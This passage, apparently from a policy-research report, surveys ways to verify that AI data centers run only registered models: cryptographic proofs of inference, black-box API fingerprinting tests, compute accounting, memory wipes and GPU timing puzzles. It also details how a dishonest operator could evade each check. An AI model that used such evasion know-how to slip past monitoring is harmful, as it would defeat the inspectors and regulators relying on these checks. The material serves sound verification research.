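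The main arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a sum of products. Many proof systems check such sums with a method called sumcheck. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck as one of the main building blocks of proofs for neural networks. Checking a sum of $2^n$ terms takes $n$ short rounds. In each round, the operator sends a simple polynomial, and the inspector replies with a random number that halves the number of terms left to sum.

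A false total can survive only if one of the random numbers happens to hit a point where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. The chance of this is at most

$$\frac{n \times d}{|F|}$$

where $d$ is the degree of the polynomials and $|F|$ is how many numbers the inspector can choose from. For a billion terms, $n$ is 30. With $d = 2$ and the $2^{124}$ or so numbers in Solberg's system, the chance is about one in $2^{118}$. The inspector doesn't even need to take part, because the operator can derive the random numbers by hashing its own earlier messages. It can therefore produce a proof after the inspector has picked a sample.

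This requires a great deal of computation from the operator. Xia and colleagues point out that AI chips are fast at arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The operator also has to commit to the intermediate values, which take up far more space than the model. Solberg counts about 600 billion committed numbers for one text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters.

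### What proofs cost in 2026

A common reference point is zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a pass through a 13-billion-parameter model for a text of 2,048 tokens. By November 2026, several systems were much faster. Solberg's system, also called Sable, proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds. Anthropic's FlashProve handles a model with about 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. Xia and colleagues also list a system from the vendor Attestable, but its figures come from the vendor's own blog post.

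| System | Model size (parameters) | GPU | Tokens proved per second | Size of one proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | A100 | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB |
| Sable | 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | About 140 MB |
| Attestable | 31 billion | H100 | 53 | About 5–8 MB |
| FlashProve | 400 billion (16 billion used per token) | H100 | 111 | About 19 MB |

The systems ran on different GPUs and don't all prove the same thing, so their speeds are only roughly comparable. Proving is still far slower than running the model. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the text.

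Proving every answer would therefore take far more computation than serving the customers, but inspectors need only a random sample. Cankaya calculates that one GPU running at zkLLM's speed can make about 108 proofs a day. If all $n$ proofs in a day succeed, inspectors can be 95% confident that the share of recorded requests that are false is below about $3/n$.

| GPUs making proofs | Proofs per day | False share that a clean day rules out |
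|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 110 | Above 2.7% |
| 10 | About 1,100 | Above 0.28% |
| 100 | About 11,000 | Above 0.028% |
| 1,000 | About 108,000 | Above 0.0028% |

These figures are for a site with 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day. The 100 GPUs in the third row would be 0.05% of the site's hardware and check one request in 1.6 million. Two A100s could make the proofs for the 150 daily samples that inspectors need in the hypothetical data center. Like replay, the proofs cover only requests in the record.

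Larger models make the calculation less certain. Cankaya assumes that a model 100 times the size takes only ten times as much compute to prove, based on how zkLLM's compute use grew across the much smaller models in its tests. On that assumption, the operator would need 1,000 GPUs to rule out a false share above 0.028%. If compute grew in proportion to the model's size, the operator would need 10,000, or 5% of the site. Longer requests also take longer to prove. In Solberg's tests, quadrupling the length of the text multiplied the proving time by 4.3.

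### Where the proofs fall short

Some of the fastest systems don't hide the model's weights. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. At 150 proofs a day, that would take about four months. FlashProve does hide the weights.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that commits to all the intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds. In the same comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. But each proof from the faster method contains some of the model's weights, so the method suits models whose weights are already public.

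Even proofs that hide the weights usually reveal the model's structure, such as the number of layers and attention heads, because the structure determines which equations the operator has to prove. Companies may regard that structure as a trade secret. Cankaya cites a design that reveals only the model's approximate scale, but it works for convolutional networks, which are mostly used for images. Song is trying to do the same for language models, but has postponed hiding the differences between types of model.

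Rounding is a bigger obstacle. Proof systems work with whole numbers, while companies normally run their models with rounded decimal arithmetic. Most systems therefore prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, which gives somewhat different answers. In Solberg's tests, the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model had the same most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. They would differ about 80 times in a 600-token answer, so the operator couldn't prove an answer produced by the ordinary version.

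The operator could serve customers with the whole-number version instead, but this would make the model slightly worse. The whole-number version scored 81.8% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. When writing 32 answers at once, it ran at 79% of the speed of a conventional 8-bit version. Cankaya would prefer to imitate the chip's exact rounding inside the proof, but describes this as an open problem.

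The systems also differ in how much of an answer they check. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, reports that FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, the most likely one after the text. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard, and neither setting checks the random choice of tokens. A stolen model's answer might therefore pass if its words are also plausible for the registered model. Sable checks the random choice against a fixed seed.

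Song proposes proving the model exactly as the company runs it. The proof covers a random selection of small steps in the computation and allows each one a margin for rounding. But by default, the method accepts an answer even if just under half of its tokens break the rule for choosing them. Song designed the method to catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper model to save money, and this default looks too loose for inspections.

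If an operator ran the registered model over a stolen model's answer, the same trick that defeats activation traces, all the computation in this proof would be genuine too. Only the tokens could reveal the trick, and many of them might match the registered model's choices. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the 32-billion-parameter model's first choice was the actual next token about 60% of the time. With random sampling the match rate would probably be lower, but a stolen model's answer might still stay under the limit.

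Lowering the limit from half to a tenth would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's prototype already needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that a useful model did the work. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows this for private weights that nobody has tied to a trusted reference.

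## Testing a service from outside with ordinary queries

Every check described so far requires the operator to run attested software, supply a proof, or let inspectors tap its cables or read its records. If the operator sells access to its model, an inspector can also open an account like any other customer, send prompts and study the answers. Researchers already test commercial AI services this way, because buyers pay for a model by name but receive only text. Most of these services run through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send prompts and receive answers. An endpoint is an address where a provider offers a model.

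Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could name their family and developer but rarely gave their size or precision correctly. When the researchers told three models in the system prompt that they were Llama, their answers generally repeated the claim. Comparing a service's answers with those of a model whose identity is known gives better evidence.

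### Comparing two sets of answers

A single answer proves little, because models choose tokens partly at random. The tester therefore collects many answers from the service and many from a trusted copy of the claimed model, called the reference, and checks whether both sets could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this as follows:

1. They chose 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked for a continuation of each.
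2. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, at the same temperature and with at most 50 tokens per answer.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions where both had the same token.
4. They combined the averages of these counts into a distance between the two sources.

If $R$ is the reference and $S$ is the service, the distance is

$$D = A_{RR} + A_{SS} - 2A_{RS}$$

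where $A_{RR}$ is the average number of matching positions between two reference answers, $A_{SS}$ is the same for two service answers, and $A_{RS}$ is the average when one answer comes from each. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 6 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 4. Then $D$ is 6 + 6 − 8 = 4. If the service really runs the reference model, all three averages should be about 6, and $D$ should be close to zero.

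Chance alone will make $D$ differ slightly from zero. To judge whether a value is too large, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate $D$, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the sources differ. This test wrongly flags an honest service about 5% of the time.

With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantization or a watermark (a statistical pattern that marks the text as the provider's). It was much weaker at telling a 16-bit copy from the 32-bit original. When Gao and colleagues replaced one model with another, the test caught every swap except some within the Llama family, where it caught about three in four. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, which could help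 inspectors enforce a rule that fine-tuned versions need their own evaluation.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial endpoints advertised as serving four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted either the 16-bit or the 32-bit version as genuine, and still found that 11 endpoints did not match the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of a Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as an OpenAI model was. The test can't show whether a provider swapped, compressed or misconfigured the model.

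Meta publishes its models' weights, so anyone can run a reference copy. Inspectors would not have one for a registered model whose weights are secret, but they could collect the model's answers during its safety evaluation and later compare the public service's answers with them. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar comparison to detect whether a service has changed over time.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

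Much shorter answers can also identify a model, because different models strongly favour different numbers when asked for a random one. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models for a number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages, including requests for a colour, an animal and a coin flip. The 326,047 answers cost $34.44. A model's fingerprint is how often it gives each answer to each question. The distance between two fingerprints is a standard measure of the difference between distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

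With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%. At the threshold where the two error rates match, it rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted the same share of false ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word queries, the rate was 10.6%. Either rate is low enough for choosing which services to examine more closely, but far too high to support an accusation.

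The method excludes models that always reason before answering, since the reasoning changes how they choose the final word. That is a serious gap if inspectors want to test the most capable models. *KBF* (2026) uses a different signal, the limits of what a model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions that would save a seller money, across 16 endpoints, and rejected none of the 16 honest controls. Sixteen controls are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

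### When only some answers come from another model

A dishonest seller can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) tested this with short random numbers and strings from 17 models. They mixed two models' real answers in known proportions and measured how many queries their test, IRIS, needed to distinguish the mixture from an honest service.

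The test needed about 8 queries when 40% of the answers came from the wrong model, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. The number doubled each time the share halved, which suggests about 160 queries at the hypothetical data center's 2% share. These figures measure how well the test ranks mixtures above honest services. The version of IRIS meant for routine use also fixes in advance how often an honest service gives a suspicious-looking answer. This guards against false alarms but takes more queries, and the number roughly quadruples each time the share halves. With enough sample answers from the reference model, a test that fixes only the overall false-alarm rate in advance needs close to twice as many queries each time the share halves.

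The method works less well on related models. In a simulated audit with 80 queries and a 30% share, it detected 85% of substitutions on average across 218 of the 272 pairs of models, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The average excludes the other 54 pairs, which were too similar to test reliably or involved a claimed model with no distinctive fingerprint.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score whole answers to ordinary prompts instead. The tester runs each answer through the claimed model and measures how surprising each token is, meaning how low a probability the model gave it. If $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$, $H_t$ the surprise that the model would expect on average at that point and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance, the score of an answer is

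$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

An answer typical of the claimed model scores near zero. If an answer's total surprise is 60, when the expected total under that model is 36 and the standard deviation is 6, its score is 4. The test counts answers that score above 3.

An honest provider may use a different temperature from the tester, which shifts every score. The test first looks for the temperature at which the batch's scores balance out to zero, then counts outliers. A substitute model should still leave a few answers that look strange at any temperature. The researchers simulated honest services with 16 to 19 different configurations and set the limit at the highest threshold any of them required, which was between five and eight outliers in 200 answers.

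On 26 endpoints that the researchers judged honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of 200 answers came from a substitute model, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. The other three settings involved the previous release of the same model. In one of them, with long answers from the developer's own platform, the test almost never detected the substitute, even with 400 requests. An audit cost at most 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

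At a 2% share, a batch of 200 answers would contain only about four from the stolen model, fewer than any of the thresholds. The tester would need a much larger batch, and would also need the claimed model's weights to calculate the scores.

| Test | Queries | What the tester needs | Measured result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sets of answers (Gao and colleagues) | About 250 | Answers from a reference copy | Median 77.4% detection of altered models | Small changes in precision |
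| One-word fingerprints (Bruckner) | About 120 | A trusted reference endpoint | 10.6% equal error rate | Models that always reason first |
| IRIS (Zhang, Zhang and Qin) | 80 | A trusted reference endpoint | 85% average detection at a 30% share | Closely related models |
| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | 200 | The claimed model's weights | At least 69% detection at a 10% share in 13 of 16 settings | The previous release of the same model |

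### Services resold under official names

Some sellers seem to offer one model under another's name. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often to customers in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested three in depth.

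The researchers sent specially written prompts to 24 endpoints and used the program LLMmap to match the answers to known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one on sale. Two services that sold access to GPT-5 gave answers that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. Three other endpoints matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from the official version's.

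Zhang and colleagues then checked their tools on six endpoints where they knew which model was running. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. The test from Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. These rates of wrong flags are far too low to explain 11 failures out of 24. Still, a match to another model shows only that the seller was probably running it.

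Ordinary benchmarks were less reliable. One service appeared to be serving Qwen2.5-7B as GPT-4o-mini. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93%, but on a harder mathematics test they scored 14.44% and 3.33%. A tester who used only the science questions might have missed the swap.

### Honest changes that look like cheating

The same tests also flag providers that run the right model in a slightly different way. Zhang, Zhang and Qin queried one open model through several providers and found that 14 of 15 pairs of providers gave distinguishable answers. They attribute this to differences in quantization and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic. In Bruckner's data, 10 of 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model gave answers that differed more than those from the closest 5% of pairs of different models.

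Settings can matter as much as hardware. API-TAIL flagged an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. When Mei and colleagues' honest configurations omitted the settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time. Adding those settings fixed the problem. As with the tolerance for rounding in replays, however, every configuration that testers accept as honest can make it easier for a dishonest provider to pass.

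The configuration behind a model name can change often, even when the name stays the same. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request to six OpenAI model names thousands of times over two months. Each response included a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration behind it. Across 69,600 responses, each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under one name. This was true even for names that include a date, which are supposed to refer to a fixed version. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the codes mean, so a new code doesn't necessarily mean new weights.

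In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable and withdrew it within four days, but the model's name stayed the same throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis see such changes as a problem for every safety evaluation, because nobody can later establish which system was evaluated. They propose "referential security", under which a safety claim counts only if later parties can check that they are dealing with the system the claim describes. That system includes the system prompt, filters and serving software as well as the weights.

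Providers could run models in attested environments, which would reveal any change to the configuration. Outsiders could also record a model's behaviour as a fingerprint and periodically compare new answers with it. Fingerprinting needs no cooperation from the provider and should eventually reveal unintended changes, but Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that it can't prove a model's identity if the provider knows which questions the tester will ask.

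A rule about registered weights may let an operator rewrite its system prompt every week but not fine-tune the model without a new evaluation. Both changes alter the answers, and an outside test can't reliably tell which one happened.

### An operator that serves every customer honestly

Researchers designed these tests to catch sellers who save money by serving a cheaper model. Such a seller profits only if ordinary customers receive the cheaper model's answers, so a tester posing as a customer may receive them too. But an operator with a stolen model can benefit by using it privately while the registered model answers every public request, including the tester's.

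In the hypothetical data center, an inspector could send the declared chatbot a million queries and find that every answer matched the reference. The calculations for a 2% share assume that each test query has a 2% chance of reaching the stolen model, but the operator routes the queries and can make that chance zero.

Better disguises for the test queries would not help in the hypothetical case, because the operator already runs the registered model for the public and doesn't need to imitate its answers. Disguised queries may deter a seller trying to save money. Bruckner argues that a provider can't easily filter out everyday questions, and that imitating a model's answers to all of them would be nearly as much work as running the model.

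The tester also sees only the traffic on its own accounts. The operator could give an accomplice a private account connected to the stolen model, or let its own staff use the model. Cankaya's proposed whitelist would cover internal use as well, but an outside query can't reach a system that has no outside customers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues point out that a service that passes today may run something else tomorrow.

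Sellers can also evade the tests. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises known test prompts, sends them to the genuine model and answers all others with a cheaper one. They also mixed answers from an 8-bit copy with those from the original. When 20% came from the copy, the test from Gao and colleagues flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag an honest service. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style were right only about half the time when telling quantized copies from originals, no better than guessing.

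Some services also report the probability of each output token, which gives much stronger evidence than the text alone. But a provider can refuse to report these probabilities or send genuine ones only to suspected testers. Cai and colleagues conclude that "no universally applicable and robust software-based method exists" for catching a determined adversary, and recommend attestation instead.

The tests of 2026 have weakened part of that conclusion, because a few hundred queries are often enough to detect a clearly different model that handles 10% of requests. Evasion remains a problem. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work showing that someone can fine-tune a weaker model to fool fingerprinting tests, and API-TAIL's measurements assume that the provider picks the diverted requests at random.

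### A first check that needs no treaty

Outside tests can still catch an operator that sells a stolen model to the public, which it might do if the model is better than anything it could build. The company that lost the model would be best placed to notice, since it has the original weights for comparison. Bruckner found an unexpected match with this kind of comparison, though it did not point to theft. Writer, a software company, markets its Palmyra X5 as its own, but the model's one-word answers were as close to those of an openly available Qwen model as two halves of the same model's answers usually are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and makes no claim about intent.

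Further training can erase such a resemblance. Nvidia based one of its Nemotron models on Llama 3.3, but the model's fingerprint was closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's. A thief could therefore train a stolen model further until its answers no longer revealed its origin. The answers would probably still differ from the registered model's, so an inspector could learn that something was wrong but not which model was running.

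Inspectors also need a direct connection to the service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that customers in China, Russia and Iran can't use OpenAI's API directly, and inspectors from a rival country might face similar restrictions. If they bought access through a reseller, they couldn't tell whether a mismatch came from the operator or the reseller.

A major advantage of these tests is that a government, company or university can start using them now, without the operator's permission. If all 1,245 services on China's register offered an API and testers had the claimed models' weights, a round of API-TAIL audits would take less than $200 in API charges and up to about 170 hours on a single GPU. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 62 honest services would fail. Repeating the test would clear those that failed by chance, but those that failed because of an unusual system prompt would fail again.

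A failed test could therefore justify asking the provider for an explanation or, where an agreement allows it, replaying some of its recorded work.

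## Showing that no spare capacity runs a second model

A stolen model can run in a data center even when replays confirm every recorded answer and the public service passes every outside test. To check for one, inspectors have to work out what else the accelerators could have run besides the declared work. If the declared work used nearly all of the accelerators' time or memory, they would have had little left for a second model.

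### Counting chip-hours

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which examines the role cloud companies could play in AI regulation, introduced the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has used on a cluster. One simple method is to multiply each chip's time in use by how busy it was and by its peak speed, then add up the results. The total is useful even if nobody knows what the customer ran, because no single piece of work can have used more than the total.

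Inspectors would use the same sum to find out what is left over. Scher and Thiergart describe a data center that keeps a register of its chips' activities, lets inspectors verify the entries, and then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Cankaya and colleagues expect repeated checks of the taps' records to support a similar argument, since the operator would have had neither the time nor the free chips for much else. For a site with $N$ chips over $H$ hours, the spare chip-hours are

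$$S = N H - \sum_j \frac{n_j}{3600\, r_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens recorded for service $j$ and $r_j$ is the number of tokens a second that one chip can produce for it.

The hypothetical site has 10,000 accelerators, so it can deliver 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the operator time-slices, its records show 19.6 million tokens a second, which accounts for 235,200 chip-hours. The stolen model used the remaining 4,800. In this simplified case, inspectors would at least know there was a gap to ask about.

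Real demand isn't steady enough for that. DeepSeek reported that on one day in February 2025, its service occupied 278 servers at the peak but only about 227 on average. If the hypothetical site had the same pattern, about 18% of its capacity, or some 44,000 chip-hours a day, would be free of customer traffic. The stolen model would need about a ninth of that, so the operator could run it without turning away any customers.

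An idle share of that size could also hide much larger violations. On the lowest reading, the threshold that Baker and colleagues set for large-scale use is 2,000 chips for two months, or 2.9 million chip-hours. The hypothetical site would accumulate that much spare capacity every 65 days.

The speed $r_j$ is another weak point, because the operator knows more about it than the inspectors do. If the chips really produce 2,000 tokens a second but the operator claims 1,960, the calculation no longer shows the 4,800 missing chip-hours. Inspectors could measure the speed by running the registered model on the operator's chips. But speed changes with the length of the prompts and the number of requests a chip handles at once, and an operator might also have private software that serves the model 2% faster than anything the inspectors have seen. The calculation needs the fastest speed the operator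 could achieve, which nobody can measure directly.

Counting chip-hours also fails to reveal spare capacity inside a busy chip. If hidden training runs alongside the declared inference, as in the evasion from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the register can still truthfully list every hour as inference. Cankaya suggests a finer accounting, in which inspectors would simulate how much memory, memory bandwidth and arithmetic the declared work should take, then compare the result with the tokens the site produced. Exact replay would help by recovering how many requests each chip processed together. Cankaya mentions others' ongoing work on this method, which was unpublished when the paper came out in June 2026.

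An operator could also reduce its spare capacity. DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, and a site could fill its quiet hours with declared jobs that inspectors can replay. This would leave fewer chip-hours unaccounted for. But if inspectors check electricity use instead, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates that more declared work gives hidden work more cover. Alternatively, the operator could concentrate the night's traffic on fewer machines and switch off the rest. Scher and Thiergart generally consider shutdowns too costly because AI systems may be doing valuable work, but that objection is much weaker for idle chips.

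### Why a single look at memory proves little

A model can't run unless its weights are in memory, so inspectors might look for spare memory instead of spare time. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 racks serves 2,880 users at once if each GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second and each user receives 50 tokens a second.

Suppose the registered model's weights take up one terabyte. Each conversation also needs working memory, the KV cache, which grows with every token. A large model might store 2,048 two-byte numbers in each of 80 layers for each token:

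$$2{,}048 \times 2 \times 80 \approx 0.33\ \text{megabytes}$$

A conversation of 10,000 tokens would then take about 3.3 gigabytes, and 2,880 of them would take about 9.4 terabytes. Together with the weights, the declared service would use 10.4 of the rack's 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. The remaining 3.1 terabytes would be enough to hold a stolen one-terabyte model and over 600 conversations with it.

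The amount of free memory depends on choices that an honest operator makes all the time. Shorter conversations or fewer users would leave more memory free. Serving software can also keep old conversations in memory in case a customer returns, so a rack's memory might look full when the declared work needs only half of it. The operator could delete those conversations whenever it wanted the space.

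The second model doesn't have to stay in memory either. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's account of tests at Amodo, puts the speed of recent solid-state drives at 8.5 to 14 gigabytes a second. If each of the rack's 18 computing trays loaded its share of the stolen weights from one such drive, the whole terabyte would load in about 6.5 seconds at the lower speed. Drives often fall short of their advertised speeds, but at a tenth of that rate loading would still take little more than a minute. An operator that needs each accelerator for only 29 minutes a day could load the stolen model once, use it and restore the registered one with little time lost. Inspecting the memory at one time of day therefore wouldn't show whether the stolen model was loaded at another.

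### Filling the memory and timing the answers

Inspectors can do better by controlling what is in the memory. A memory challenge is a timed question that a machine can answer in time only if certain data is in its own memory. If the inspector's data fills the memory completely, there is no room for anything else:

1. The operator stops its work and fills every part of the memory with random data that the inspector has specified.
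2. The inspector's device asks for the contents of locations that the operator can't predict.
3. The device checks each answer and how long it took to arrive.

The inspector's data has to be random because the operator could compress patterned data and use the freed space. To keep a terabyte of stolen weights in the rack's 13.5 terabytes, the operator would have to leave out about 7.4% of the inspector's data. Forty random questions would have about a 95% chance of hitting a missing piece, and a hundred would almost certainly hit one.

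The time limit stops the operator from storing the missing pieces elsewhere. According to Cankaya, a server reads its own main memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from a neighbouring server takes about 1 to 2 microseconds and reading from a very fast solid-state drive takes about 3 microseconds. On a carefully tuned connection, timing varies randomly by only tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so Cankaya estimates that the extra delay would be about ten times the random variation. This requires the timer to be right at the server's network connection.

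A memory challenge used this way is a memory wipe, because it forces the operator to delete whatever the memory held. The wipe also removes any weights already stored inside the servers, which taps on the storage links would miss. Any model that runs on the machines afterward must have come in through a link that inspectors can tap.

If inspectors wiped drives or neighbouring servers one after another, the operator could move the stolen weights to one that had already been wiped. Inspectors would therefore have to wipe all connected machines at the same time, or disconnect a group before wiping it and reconnect it only through the taps.

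### What a wipe costs and what engineers have tested

Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Its program overwrote all of an attached drive and more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of main memory. The remaining memory held the stripped-down operating system that ran the test.

Sending the random data over the network would be slow for large systems. A rack with 500 terabytes of memory and drives would need two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. Amodo instead sends a short random seed and has the machine compute the data from it. The memory location $n$ receives the value

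$$L(n) = H(n \,\|\, L(p_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, L(p_k))$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $p_1$ to $p_k$ are locations whose values the machine has already computed. To find a value it didn't store, a cheating machine would have to recompute a chain of earlier ones. The wipe is secure if that takes more hashes than the machine can do before the deadline. A 32-core server processor in Amodo's test managed 40.9 million hashes a second, or about 41,000 in the one millisecond allowed, so Amodo chose a structure in which a missing value costs at least 65,536.

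Many of the values in such a structure are too easy to recompute, so the machine has to discard them. If Amodo treated 130 gibibytes of memory as a single structure, the processor would have to compute over 2,000 values for each one it could keep, which would take about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into many small structures and computing them in parallel was far faster. From measurements on a server with Nvidia H200 GPUs, Amodo estimates that the process would take 43 minutes for the memory of one GB200 tray, not counting its drives. This replaces an earlier estimate that left out part of the security requirement. Cankaya expects tens of minutes for the fast memory of a whole group of servers.

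Drives take much longer to fill. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and averaged only about 160 mebibytes a second, so filling it took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of drives in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. Writing to several drives in parallel might help, and Amodo wants to know whether data centers could keep their storage outside the computing trays.

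The downtime limits how often inspectors could demand a wipe. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3% of the site's capacity, more than the 2% that the operator is diverting in the hypothetical case. A monthly wipe would take up 0.1%, or over 3% if it included the drives. With a month between wipes, inspectors would rely heavily on the taps to monitor what the operator loads in the meantime.

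Wiping will always miss some memory. Amodo thinks it can get the unwiped part below one gibibyte per tray with a minimal operating system, but it still has to fit the GPU's drivers. One gibibyte is about a thousandth of the size of a large model. But the hypothetical site would have 2,500 trays if it used GB200 systems, and a gibibyte from each would total more than 2.5 terabytes. Inspectors would therefore have to check that the unwiped memory in each tray holds only the approved software. Network switches also contain memory, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

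Researchers have tested precise timing checks mainly where the timer sits close to the memory. Cankaya describes SAGE, which keeps a GPU's processing units fully occupied with a checksum, so that any hidden data would have to sit in slower memory. Its timer runs in a protected part of the same machine's processor, so inspectors would have to trust hardware that the operator owns. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) makes a similar check on ordinary ARM hardware without secret keys or special security chips. In tests, it detected hidden code as short as one instruction, with almost no misses and very few false alarms. Cankaya notes that its timer, a trusted microcontroller, needs its own low-noise connection to the machine.

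As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a timer on a data center's network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. Amodo's estimates don't fill this gap. Its one-millisecond deadline is too short for a machine to recompute the data, but a neighbouring server could deliver a stored copy hundreds of times faster than that. Until someone demonstrates the finer timing, inspectors would have to wipe the machines at the same time or disconnect them.

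### Puzzles that keep a chip busy

A wipe interrupts the declared service, but inspectors could also test accelerators while they are working. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues measured how other work on a GPU affects the time the GPU takes to solve a set problem in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). They assume that neither the GPU nor the computer it is plugged into can be trusted, so the tests use only the answers and their timing.

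Their first test is a proof of work, the kind of puzzle used in bitcoin mining. The GPU has to find an input whose hash falls below a target, which it can do only by trying many inputs. The inspector can check the answer with a single hash. An Nvidia T4, a small data-center GPU, found solutions more slowly when it was also running a language model, and a model using 9 gigabytes of memory slowed it more than one using 2.

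Two other tests use different parts of the chip. A delay function is a long chain of calculations that the GPU has to do in order, so the time it takes is much more predictable. The matrix puzzle makes the GPU multiply grids of 32,768 by 32,768 numbers on the same specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. On an H100, larger language models running alongside the matrix puzzle caused longer delays.

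The remaining test checks memory. The inspector places a large block of random data in the GPU's fast memory and, at unpredictable moments up to two minutes apart, asks for a hash that depends on the data and a fresh random number. With a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data had moved to the server's ordinary memory. A 72-billion-parameter model did not fit beside the block and pushed part of it out, which visibly delayed the answers.

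| Test | What delays the answer | Cost to the declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Other work that uses the GPU's cores and memory | Constant extra load and slower service |
| Delay function | Other work on the general-purpose cores | Constant extra load and slower service |
| Matrix puzzle | Other work on the matrix circuits | High power use |
| Data held in fast memory | Moving the data out to make room | Little extra power, but a large block of memory |

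The memory test looks the most useful of the four because it can occupy capacity that the operator claims not to need. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so filling 60 of them with test data would leave too little for most large models. But if the operator declared a machine idle, inspectors could fill most of its memory and keep checking that the data was still there. A hidden model would have to push the data out or run in the little space that remained. On a rack in use, the test data could fill the 3.1 terabytes left over in the earlier example, although the operator would then have less room for a sudden rise in customers.

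Proof of work gives weaker evidence of a small diversion, because the time to find a solution has a standard deviation as large as its average. If the operator slowed every accelerator by 2%, inspectors would have to time roughly 27,000 puzzles to detect it with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the slowdown. That is fewer than three puzzles per accelerator, but inspectors would also need to know the normal speed to well within 2%, even as the declared workload varied. Finding 200 accelerators that ran the stolen model full-time would be easier, because each would be much slower than its neighbours.

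The operator might also have another chip solve the puzzle. Monfared and colleagues propose identifying a GPU's type by its characteristic rounding errors, but this can't distinguish two GPUs of the same type. In a building with 10,000 identical accelerators, a few truly idle ones could solve the puzzles sent to those running the stolen model. Inspectors could make this harder by challenging every supposedly idle accelerator at the same moment, so that none had time to solve another's puzzle.

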